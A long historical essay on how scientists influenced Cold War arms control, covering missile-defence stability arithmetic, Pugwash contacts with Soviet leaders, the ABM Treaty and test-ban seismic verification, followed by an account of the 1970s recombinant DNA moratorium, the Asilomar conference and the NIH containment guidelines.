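Each superpower deterred the other by keeping enough weapons to strike back after a surprise attack. Strategists called this balance stable if neither side would gain by attacking first, even in a crisis. Missile defence can upset this balance, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack would destroy 80% of the victim's. If A attacks, B's 200 remaining warheads all reach A, so A has good reason not to attack. A then builds 150 interceptors, each of which stops one warhead. If A attacks now, only 50 of the 200 get through.

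B will want to restore its deterrent. For 200 warheads to get past the interceptors, 350 must survive A's attack. Only a fifth survive, so B needs 1,750 in all, or 750 more than it has. In general, if a defence stops *D* warheads and a share *s* of the victim's arsenal survives an attack, the victim needs *D/s* extra warheads to offset the defence. If B put its extra warheads on submarines that A could not find, all of them would survive and 150 would be enough. Either way, B can cancel the defence by building more weapons, and A may respond by building more of its own.

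The defence also makes it more valuable to strike first. The table gives the number of B's warheads that reach A.

| | A has no defence | A has 150 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| **B fires first, with 1,000 warheads** | 1,000 | 850 |
| **B waits, and retaliates with 200** | 200 | 50 |

Without the defence, B lands five times as many warheads by firing first as by waiting, and with it, 17 times as many. A also has more reason to strike first, because only 50 warheads would come back if it attacked, while up to 850 could arrive if it waited. Each government would also know that the other was tempted to strike first, which would make waiting look even more dangerous.

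The example assumes that the interceptors work perfectly and protect cities. Interceptors around missile silos could have the opposite effect, because more of the victim's missiles would survive a surprise attack. The argument also assumes that an extra warhead costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it. But a defence does not have to work well to start an arms race, because cautious planners on the other side will assume it works well.

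The Soviet Union built 64 interceptors at Moscow. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2025) writes that the United States responded by developing missiles that carried several warheads each, which added thousands of warheads to its arsenal. By the arithmetic above, 64 perfect interceptors would have justified between 64 and 320 extra warheads. American planners expected the Soviet system to grow, which explains part of the difference. But they also wanted multiple warheads to attack more targets, so the Moscow system was probably not the only cause of the build-up.

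### How the idea spread in America

Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) is the standard account of where this thinking came from. Adler argues that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the international practice of nuclear arms control. Nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders had to base their expectations on theories and abstract models, which the community supplied. Because the models looked scientific and technical, outsiders found them hard to challenge.

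The community had two camps. One thought international conflict came from nations' clashing interests, while the other thought weapons themselves caused tension and that reducing them would ease it. Both saw short-term value in arms control, and Adler treats this agreement as enough to make them one community. He is using Haas's definition loosely, because it requires shared beliefs about causes and the camps disagreed about what causes wars. They did share a narrower belief about which weapons would tempt a government to strike first, which was the one that mattered for missile defence.

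Many of the members knew one another. In about 1960, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran an arms control seminar whose participants included the economist Thomas Schelling, the political scientist Henry Kissinger, the chemist Paul Doty, McGeorge Bundy and Jerome Wiesner (Evangelista, 2023, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*). Bundy and Wiesner joined Kennedy's White House in 1961, and Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser in 1969. So the ideas reached the government partly because people who held them went to work there. Adler also credits the community with working out methods of verification, winning over members of Congress, helping to prepare the American position for the ABM talks, and passing its ideas to the Soviet Union.

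In Washington, scientists had access to the president but could not stop missile defence. In January 1967 President Johnson asked the current and former presidential science advisers whether to build a defence against Soviet missiles, and all of them advised against it. Nixon, then preparing to run for president, was attacking the administration for letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missile defence. In September the administration announced a smaller system, which it said would protect the country against China.

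The Army planned to place nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities, and residents protested. Von Hippel says that Congress began to listen to the scientific critics only after these protests. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to cut off money for the system. The system survived, but Nixon could no longer be sure of finishing it, which made it attractive to trade away.

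Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, thinks accounts like Adler's flatter the experts. He made his case in the book *Strange Stability* and summarised it in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). He argues that American strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability, and later used the theory flexibly to justify policies they favoured for other reasons. Many of them worked for military institutions and weapons contractors. They always recommended more research and development, and put much effort into arguing that disarmament was unrealistic.

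*Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), an essay on Wilson's book, retells the book's account of a well-known article against missile defence that the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published in *Scientific American* in 1968. Their first draft supported the system, and the magazine's editors guided them towards opposing it. Both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time. Later scientists who took them as a model of the independent expert did not know this. Matias sees a similar risk in debates about AI, where experts who warn of future dangers may gain money and influence from their warnings.

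The ABM Treaty fits Wilson's interpretation in one respect, because it limited the deployment of defences but left much research on them unrestricted. His evidence on contracts is a reason to distrust the scientists' claim to independence, but it does not show that the argument about stability was wrong or that it failed to persuade anyone in Moscow.

### From American scientists to Soviet leaders

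Matthew Evangelista has made the fullest case that it did persuade people in Moscow. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), used Russian archives and interviews on both sides to study how unofficial groups influenced Soviet policy. His explanation of the ABM Treaty has four steps:

1. American scientists concluded that missile defences were destabilising.
2. They persuaded influential Soviet scientists at Pugwash conferences and in smaller meetings.
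3. The Soviet scientists passed the argument on to their country's leaders.
4. The leaders agreed to limit missile defences partly because of it.

In a published paper presented at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defence would speed up the arms race. They had already worked out the argument in the United States, so Pugwash spread the idea but did not produce it.

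There is strong evidence that they changed the mind of at least one Soviet scientist, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who led the Soviet group at Pugwash. Accounts of his views vary, but he seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year. Two American scientists who met him before and after the change attributed it to the informal meetings he attended in between. Some of these took place in the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a smaller offshoot of Pugwash that Doty and Millionshchikov chaired together. According to von Hippel, it met after Pugwash conferences until 1975. The main conferences were large and infrequent, and the Americans needed several long conversations to persuade a sceptic.

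Accepting the argument about removing the temptation to strike first was a considerable change for a Soviet participant. The Soviet military at the time planned to strike first if it believed an American attack was coming, and the argument made little sense under that plan. The Americans could also explain why limits would serve Soviet interests, while articles in American journals mostly discussed American interests.

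Much of this evidence comes from people recalling their own success. *The Paradox of State Strength* (Evangelista 1995) cites interviews with Ruina in 1988 and Doty in 1993, more than twenty years after the conversations. Few documents record what other Soviet scientists thought, so inferring the rest of the delegation's views from Millionshchikov's takes some guesswork.

Some Soviet scientists reached the same view without Pugwash. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee in July 1967 urging it to accept an American proposal to halt missile defences. He had read the American arguments but never attended a Pugwash conference. But Sakharov was unusually independent, and most of his colleagues would have been less likely to adopt an American idea from reading alone. The Pugwash meetings probably changed minds that would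 otherwise have changed later or not at all.

There is little evidence that the scientists went on to advise their leaders, but they had opportunities to do so. Millionshchikov and his colleagues had personal and institutional connections to party leader Leonid Brezhnev, prime minister Alexei Kosygin and members of the government's commission on arms control. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them, and the dispute drew political leaders' attention. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Study Group that December. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, argued for a policy based on deterrence at an important meeting on offensive weapons.

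Historians have found very little evidence that a Pugwash scientist put the case against missile defence directly to Brezhnev or Kosygin. This does not prove that nobody did, because the Soviet government made policy in secret and few records are available of any advice its leaders received on arms control. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, says the organisation's complicated structure also makes historians' work harder. Von Hippel says that the Soviet scientists "convinced their leadership", but the available documents do not support so definite a claim.

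### Other reasons for the treaty

The Soviet government's position on missile defence changed between 1967 and 1969. In June 1967 Johnson and Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, met Kosygin at Glassboro, in New Jersey. McNamara explained the case against missile defence, and by his account Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. By the time official arms talks opened in November 1969, Soviet negotiators were willing to say that missile defences could be destabilising. Evangelista takes this as a sign that people who believed the argument had been advising the Soviet leaders. But the negotiators may only have been using terms that the Americans would welcome.

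The exchange at Glassboro also shows that Soviet leaders could hear the argument from American officials. They kept hearing it throughout the talks, so they would have known about it even if no Soviet scientist had ever attended Pugwash. But Kosygin had little reason to trust McNamara about which weapons the Soviet Union should give up, and an eminent Soviet scientist making the same argument would have been easier to believe. However, by June 1967 the Pugwash scientists had been discussing missile defence for more than three years and had evidently not yet persuaded Kosygin.

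Doubts about the technology are a more serious rival explanation. If Soviet leaders had decided by 1969 that no defence could stop a large American attack, they would have lost almost nothing by limiting missile defences and would not have needed the argument about stability. If they still hoped to build a good defence, as Evangelista thinks, they needed a reason to give it up, and the scientists' argument is the best candidate. The surviving evidence does not settle the question, and the two possibilities seem about equally likely. Scientists may have influenced the leaders in either case, but pessimism about the technology would have come from Soviet engineers and technical reviews, not from conversations with Americans.

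Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted some kind of arms control agreement to improve relations with the United States. This explains why they negotiated, but not why they would give up a weapon they believed in. Combined with doubts about the technology, though, it would explain the treaty quite well without the scientists' influence.

The American decision in September 1967 to deploy a missile defence gave the Soviet Union another motive to accept a ban. Until then, a ban would have meant giving up the Moscow system and getting nothing in return, since the United States had no system of its own. Afterwards, a ban could stop an American system that might prove better than the Soviet one. Evangelista adds wider conditions that favoured cooperation, including rough equality between the two nuclear arsenals, the cost of the arms race, and Soviet memories of the Second World War.

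These points suggest that the Soviet scientists made their leaders more willing to accept a limit they already had several reasons to want. It is much less certain that the leaders would have refused the limit without the scientists' influence.

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two countries reduced this to one site each. The treaty had no end date and came with a permanent commission on compliance, which made it a clear case of institutionalisation. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

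The treaty did less to slow the arms race than the theory had predicted. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not of warheads, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly. Neither country was close to building a defence that could stop a full attack. The diplomatic result may have been more important, because the two agreements were the first between the superpowers to limit their main nuclear forces, and later negotiators built on them.

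### Reports to Moscow and messages to Hanoi

In September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed, Millionshchikov drafted a memorandum for the Presidium of the Academy of Sciences on what Pugwash had achieved in fifteen years. Evangelista found it among Millionshchikov's papers. In it, Millionshchikov claimed that governments had examined several Pugwash proposals and used them in working out treaties. He named six agreements: the test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty barring nuclear weapons from the seabed, the Biological Weapons Convention, the ABM Treaty and its companion agreement on missile launchers.

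Millionshchikov had good reason to exaggerate, because he led the Soviet side of Pugwash and was writing to the leaders of the institution whose support it needed. The list covers most of the important arms control treaties of the previous decade, including the test ban, which had left out Pugwash's sealed seismic stations. He could also say that governments had "used" a proposal without showing that it had changed their decisions.

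The memorandum is better evidence of what the Soviet establishment valued. Millionshchikov wrote that the meetings mattered because well-informed people could talk there and then unofficially brief the government bodies that dealt with the same problems. He evidently thought this would impress his readers. The memorandum supports the idea that Soviet participants reported back, which makes the lack of records about their advice a little less damaging to Evangelista's case.

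Governments also used the Pugwash network to deliver their own messages. In June 1967, the United States was bombing North Vietnam and had no direct talks with its government. At a Pugwash meeting in Paris that month, Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who advised the State Department, met Herbert Marcovitch, a French microbiologist. Marcovitch offered to approach the North Vietnamese through his friend Raymond Aubrac, a former leader of the French Resistance. Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese president, had stayed at Aubrac's house in 1946.

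The two Frenchmen flew to Hanoi in July and saw Ho and his prime minister, Pham Van Dong. When they returned, Kissinger passed their account to Washington, where officials code-named the contact "Pennsylvania". In August the administration offered, through the two men, to stop the bombing if this would lead promptly to productive talks. The administration said it would assume that North Vietnam would not take military advantage of the pause.

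American aircraft bombed Hanoi heavily while the offer was on its way, and the North Vietnamese refused to let Marcovitch and Aubrac visit again. The two men gave the offer to North Vietnam's representative in Paris instead. He stopped seeing them in October. By then Johnson had made essentially the same offer publicly, in a speech in San Antonio at the end of September.

Pennsylvania was a back channel, an unofficial route by which messages or proposals reach a decision-maker. The scientists opened it quickly, contributing an introduction and some personal trust but no expertise. The Johnson administration decided what to offer and what to bomb, and the scientists had no influence over the bombing that undermined the channel. Kubbig (1998) describes the Pugwash scientists as icebreakers during both the Vietnam War and the Cold War, but also notes the limits of what the forum could do.

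### A statistical test

In *Transnational Scientific Communities Facilitate Cooperation in the International Nuclear Regime*, the political scientist Ted Chen looked for a connection between scientists' meetings and treaties from 1957 to 2007. He collected data on nuclear treaties and on about 5,000 participants in Pugwash meetings, divided the data into five periods, and built a two-layer network for each. The upper layer links states that cooperate through nuclear treaties. The lower layer links scientists who took part in Pugwash together. Each scientist is also linked to his or her own country.

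Chen was interested in a pattern with four sides: two states cooperate on a treaty, and a scientist from one of them attends Pugwash with a scientist from the other. Some of these patterns will arise by chance, especially among countries that sign many treaties and send many scientists. To find out whether there were more than chance would produce, he used an exponential random graph model, which gives every possible network *Y* a probability:

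Pr(*Y*, *θ*) = *κ*⁻¹ exp{*θ*′*x*(*Y*)}

Here *x*(*Y*) is a list of counts of patterns in the network, *θ* holds a weight for each pattern, and *κ* makes the probabilities add up to one. If the weight on the four-sided pattern is positive, a link that completes such a pattern is more likely to exist than a similar link that does not. With a weight of 0.2, for example, each four-sided pattern that a link completes would multiply its odds by about 1.22. The model also accounts for other reasons for links, such as region, trade, possession of nuclear weapons, similar treaty commitments, and the tendency of countries with a common partner to cooperate with each other.

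Chen found that in four of the five periods, the two layers matched more closely than chance would explain. From 1985 to 1990 and from 1991 to 1999, states with open political systems accounted for the result. He thinks this supports his explanation that scientists bring home useful information, because scientists in open systems can reach officials more easily.

The study includes every country and meeting in the data, which answers the complaint that historians select only the famous successes. But it cannot show whether scientists' contacts or cooperation between their states came first. Chen describes the two as reinforcing each other, with states also limiting what their scientists may do. Two governments whose relations are improving might both sign a treaty and let their scientists meet, and the controls do not fully rule this out. The study also counts treaties as the same general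 kind of link, whether or not a Pugwash participant had anything to do with them.

Chen's result for open systems also seems to conflict with Evangelista's argument that Soviet scientists had privileged access because their leaders respected them, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups. Both may be right, because Chen measures an average over many countries, most of whose scientists had no special standing. In a closed state, a few scientists may have excellent access while the rest have none.

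### Velikhov and Gorbachev

Missile defence returned to the agenda in March 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to intercept Soviet missiles from space. Critics called it Star Wars. Three physicists who worked against it describe what followed in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy who had developed high-powered lasers, organised a committee of Soviet scientists to respond. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Academy's Space Research Institute, led several of its studies. They recommended that the Soviet Union develop much cheaper ways to defeat the American system instead of building a similar one.

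The committee also wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they still opposed missile defence. Von Hippel, then chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, and its director, Jeremy Stone, replied that they wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened. The two groups began to visit each other. In April 1985 Stone advised his Soviet hosts to stop treating Star Wars as an obstacle to disarmament. "Disarmament in and of itself might be the answer to Star Wars," he told them, as quoted by Evangelista. He reasoned that Americans would see less need to pay for a defence if both countries were reducing their offensive weapons. At the Pugwash conferences of the 1950s, it would have been hard to imagine an American advising the Soviet side on how to influence American politics.

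Velikhov had better access than any earlier Soviet participant in such talks. In December 1984 the party's Central Committee invited him to accompany Mikhail Gorbachev, a rising member of the leadership, on a visit to Britain. He became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who took over as Soviet leader in March 1985. On 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests. He planned to resume them after the end of the year, but extended the moratorium through 1986 even though Reagan refused to join.

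Velikhov's exact part in the decision to stop testing is uncertain. Gorbachev had Khrushchev's 1958 moratorium as a precedent, and he saw the Western peace movements as allies. Other experts could also reach the leadership. Yevgeny Chazov, the Kremlin's doctor, helped to lead International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which also campaigned against testing. Evangelista concludes that the wider community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on testing and missile defence in the 1980s. He draws on party files, memoirs and an interview with Velikhov himself.

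### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Velikhov's part in the effort to verify a test ban is much better documented. American opponents of a ban still said that nobody could verify it. Some claimed that the Soviet Union could make an explosion's seismic signal 300 times smaller by setting it off in a huge underground cavern. In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, with private money and without asking anyone's permission. Von Hippel, who was there, offered to look for Western groups that might fund it.

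Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had been working on a similar plan, which he presented at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. The council and the Soviet Academy would jointly run seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and the main American one, in Nevada. Despite what he had said in Copenhagen, Velikhov did need permission. He spent the weekend consulting colleagues and seeking government approval, then signed the agreement. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their own instruments on 9 July and began to set up three stations. The Soviet government was now admitting foreign crews, who Khrushchev's government had feared would spy.

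The seismologists wanted to show that high-frequency signals made small explosions easier to identify. Von Hippel and colleagues illustrate this with recordings from a group of instruments in Norway on 14 September 1979. The record shows a distant earthquake between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, which is closer to the range seismologists normally used for earthquakes. Between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz, a short, sharp signal from a test of only half a kiloton in Kazakhstan stands out. Instruments near the test sites could record still higher frequencies, which fade over long distances. The teams placed permanent seismometers in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise, and set off chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

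These measurements mattered because the same explosion can produce a stronger or weaker signal at a distance depending on the rock. The Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of testing above the agreed limit of 150 kilotons, and its case depended on estimates of explosion size from distant signals. The stations could not show how well they would detect a secret Soviet test, because there were no Soviet tests to record during the moratorium. But they produced data that nobody in the West had been able to collect before. They also proved that the Soviet government would allow foreign scientists near the site, when earlier advocates of a test ban could only argue that it might.

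The project had a visible effect in Washington. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure that would have stopped American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Markey showed the House of Representatives the first seismogram from Kazakhstan, and the House passed the measure in August 1986, but it did not become law. The Senate took another six years to support a halt to testing, and President George H. W. Bush signed a moratorium in October 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but nine of the countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it.

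Von Hippel and colleagues write as proud participants, and their claim that Soviet openness had a "dramatic impact" on the House leaves out other causes. A mass movement to freeze the arms race had been pressing Congress since the early 1980s, and many representatives already favoured a test ban. The stations gave them a better answer to the objection about verification. There is strong evidence that the Soviet decision to admit the Americans depended on the scientists. They made a specific proposal, Velikhov took it to the government, and the stations followed within weeks. There is no sign that either government would have arranged this in 1986 without Velikhov and Cochran.

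Velikhov used the same method in a dispute about the ABM Treaty in 1987. He arranged for a delegation that included three members of the US House to visit a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty required early-warning radars to be at the edge of a country and to face outwards, so American officials had called this one a violation. The visitors could see that it had no protection against nearby nuclear explosions and that its wavelength was too long to direct interceptors. It was an early-warning radar in the wrong place, which was a breach of the treaty but not the start of a nationwide defence. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation two years later, and the government began to tear the radar down.

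This influence depended heavily on how the Soviet state worked. Evangelista argues that the changes after 1989 made scientists and activists freer to promote their ideas but less able to get them adopted. Velikhov had only to persuade Gorbachev while power was concentrated at the top, but once it was more widely shared, many other people could block a proposal, even one from a reformer with access to the leader.

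In 1988 the Natural Resources Defense Council brought Soviet seismologists to Nevada, as the original agreement had promised. In August and September, teams from the two governments each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The private project had shown that such visits were possible, but the Reagan administration wanted the government visits so that it could check Soviet tests against the existing size limit. It still opposed a complete ban on testing.

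## The recombinant DNA moratorium and Asilomar, 1971 to 1980

The molecular biologists who worried about recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms) in the 1970s were doing the experiments themselves. They could start by halting their own work, whereas nuclear scientists had to persuade governments to limit weapons that the governments controlled. In July 1974 a group of leading American researchers called for a worldwide moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. The following February about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work should resume. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of American medical research, then turned their conclusions into rules. Asilomar became the best-known example of scientists regulating themselves, and AI researchers later adopted it as a precedent,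 notably in a 2015 case study by Katja Grace and a 2017 meeting at the same centre.

### Janet Mertz's experiment

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, was preparing to put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria. The virus, SV40, lives in monkeys and causes tumours in hamsters. Mertz wanted the bacteria to make many copies of chosen pieces of the virus's DNA, which she could then return to animal cells to study which genes helped make the cells cancerous.

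An experiment of this kind has four steps:

1. Scientists take a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries and copies separately from its chromosome.
2. They cut open the ring, and cut up the foreign DNA, with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs.
3. They mix the pieces, and another enzyme seals some of the foreign DNA into the ring.
4. They put the ring into a bacterium. The bacterium copies it whenever it divides, so one cell grows into a colony, or clone, whose members all carry the same foreign DNA.

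Mertz and her colleague Ronald Davis made the method much easier in 1972. They used an enzyme called EcoRI, which cuts DNA at the sequence GAATTC. It cuts the two strands at different points, so each piece ends in a short single strand with the letters AATT. In DNA, A pairs with T, so this ending sticks to any other ending EcoRI makes, whether the DNA comes from a virus, a frog or a person.

In June 1971 Mertz described her plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg and urged him to stop. Mertz planned to use *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which also lives in the human gut. If a laboratory worker swallowed the altered bacteria, the bacteria might survive or pass the plasmid to the worker's own gut bacteria. Pollack feared that a cancer-causing gene could then spread from person to person. Nobody knew how likely this was. Millions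 of people had received polio vaccine containing SV40 in the 1950s without obvious harm, but bacteria could carry the genes into the body by a new route.

Berg saw no real danger at first, but he postponed the experiment after consulting other scientists. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), a history published for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, shows that Mertz also made her own decision, for broader reasons. As an undergraduate she had taken a course that discussed eugenic and military uses of genetic engineering, and she thought society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was beneficial. In 1972 she joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid that could have multiplied in bacteria, then destroyed the combined DNA. The scientists who later led the debate took up Pollack's concern about safety but mostly left out Mertz's question about who should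 decide.

### From a letter to a moratorium

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private meeting for specialists, that he and the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics and grown the combined plasmid in *E. coli*. Two researchers asked the organisers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards, and the organisers set aside half an hour on the last morning.

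The participants decided to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a study committee. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that only a slim majority wanted to publish the request, which appeared in *Science* that September. The Academy put Berg in charge. His committee met for a day in April 1974, and in July it published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

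- giving bacteria resistance to an antibiotic, or the ability to make a toxin, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The letter also advised scientists to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. It asked the NIH director to create an advisory committee that would write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

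Berg's committee at first included no plasmid specialists. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Cohen feared for his field and threatened to write a separate letter. Berg then invited him to sign the committee's letter, and Boyer and two other leading researchers signed too. The final letter therefore had the support of people who were giving up experiments they could have been the first to do. Fredrickson directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, so he was judging a process he had helped to run.

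Scientists in other countries largely observed the moratorium. The British Medical Research Council stopped the experiments named in the letter, and the French research agency imposed a similar halt through its grants. The British public was already nervous because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people. A company that sold restriction enzymes told Singer's laboratory, in a notice enclosed with a shipment, that nobody should use them for the deferred experiments.

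Historians have found no clear case of anyone breaking the moratorium, but nobody inspected laboratories, so a violation could have gone unnoticed. The moratorium was also easy to keep because it lasted only seven months, few laboratories could yet do the work, and scientists who studied other kinds of DNA could carry on.

### The Asilomar conference

Berg chose the participants, with advice from his fellow organisers. Peterson counts 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. A few of the scientists worked for companies, including Merck and General Electric. The journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

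The virologist David Baltimore opened the meeting on 24 February 1975. He told the participants that if they could not reach a consensus, they had no one else to turn to. He also set aside the genetic engineering of humans and the use of gene splicing in weapons, because ethical and political questions might obscure the technical discussion.

The specialists disagreed about the technical questions as well. A group that studied plasmids sorted experiments into six classes, from those with insignificant hazards to those that nobody should do. A group that studied animal viruses thought the National Cancer Institute's existing laboratory rules were enough for most of the work. One of its members, Andrew Lewis, dissented because he wanted researchers to wait for safer plasmids and viruses. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without detailed restrictions.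 Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked which members of the plasmid group had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted they had little such experience.

Berg later said that the debate turned when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the grade. Scientists who disagreed about recombinant DNA in general could then agree on particular experiments. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, won support for weakening the bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory. If this worked, safety would depend less on careful workers and expensive buildings.

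The participants also worried about losing control. On the third evening, lawyers described how an injured worker might sue, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over laboratory rules. Fredrickson says this strengthened the scientists' determination to finish what they had started. The organisers worked through the night on a statement. As lunch approached the next day, Berg called a vote on the whole statement, although Cohen protested that he had not seen the final wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and Watson.

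The new NIH advisory committee, which Berg's letter had requested, met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. None of the nuclear scientists' proposals had become official policy so quickly.

### How the rules worked

NIH published its permanent guidelines on 23 June 1976 and said in a press release that they were stricter than the Asilomar statement (NIH, 1976). According to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977), they prohibited some experiments altogether, such as those using the most dangerous natural pathogens or the genes for botulinum toxin. They also prohibited releasing altered organisms into the environment. All other experiments required set levels of physical and biological containment.

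Physical containment kept organisms inside the laboratory. At the lowest level, P1, scientists followed standard practice for handling microbes. P2 and P3 required special procedures and equipment, including safety cabinets and rooms with lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flowed in. P4 laboratories were isolated facilities of the kind used for the most dangerous diseases, and the country had only a few.

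All three levels of biological containment used K12, a strain of *E. coli* that had grown in laboratories for decades and did not normally settle in the human gut. EK1 used K12 with ordinary plasmids or viruses. For EK2, scientists had to alter the bacteria or the plasmids and show in laboratory tests that the foreign DNA would survive outside the lab at a rate no higher than one in 100 million. For EK3, they also had to confirm this in animals, including humans or other primates. By January 1977, nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval.

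Under the EK2 limit, the chance that any foreign DNA would survive depended on the number of bacteria involved. If a worker swallowed 1,000 bacteria, that chance would be about one in 100,000. But a ten-litre culture might contain ten trillion bacteria, and the DNA in about 100,000 of them would survive. This helps explain why the guidelines limited any culture known to make a harmful product to ten litres and also required physical containment.

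The levels depended on the source of the DNA. The table shows the rules for "shotgun" experiments, in which scientists cut up all of an organism's DNA and put the unsorted fragments into *E. coli*.

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Humans and other primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
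| Harmless plants, and simple organisms such as yeast | P2 with EK1 |

A scientist looking for an insulin gene among fragments of rat DNA therefore needed a P3 laboratory and an EK2 system. If the scientist first purified the gene to 99% and showed it contained nothing harmful, either level could drop one step. The same search in human DNA required a P4 laboratory, since no EK3 system existed. The committee treated human DNA as more dangerous because it might contain viruses that infect people, or genes that would work in the human body.

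Mertz's experiment would have needed P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3, because her foreign DNA came from an animal virus. SV40 was in the cancer institute's low-risk group, so it was not on the prohibited list. Five years after Pollack's telephone call, the rules allowed the experiment in a few maximum-security laboratories.

These rankings were guesses. Singer calls the hazards conjectural, and the guidelines set precautions high so that NIH could lower them as evidence came in.

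### Who had to follow them

The guidelines were not law and originally bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Anyone applying for an NIH grant had to estimate the hazards and describe the containment, and the institution had to certify that it had suitable facilities. The scientists who reviewed the grant then checked these claims. A researcher who broke the rules could lose the grant, but NIH had no funding to withdraw from a company spending its own money, so it could only ask companies to comply.

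This worked as well as it did because the federal government paid for most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. Other agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, soon applied the guidelines to their own grants. NIH also showed that it would penalize researchers. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission, and NIH restricted his funding for three years. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly later sent it proposals voluntarily.

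The committee that wrote the rules had close ties to the scientists who had to follow them. Eight of its 14 members in July 1976 had attended Asilomar. One of them, David Hogness, had signed Berg's letter, and another, Waclaw Szybalski, had voted against the Asilomar statement. The committee's only social scientist was a specialist in public affairs.

### How the rules loosened

In June 1977 experts on infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that scientists were very unlikely to turn K12 into an epidemic pathogen by accident. NIH researchers also came close to testing Pollack's fear directly. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The discovery of introns was also reassuring. Introns are stretches inside many animal genes that a cell must remove before it can use the gene's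 instructions. Bacteria cannot remove them, so most animal genes would not work in *E. coli*.

NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. Walters, a member of the committee, estimates that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most. This is a judgement, and nobody can measure what scientists would have discovered in that time.

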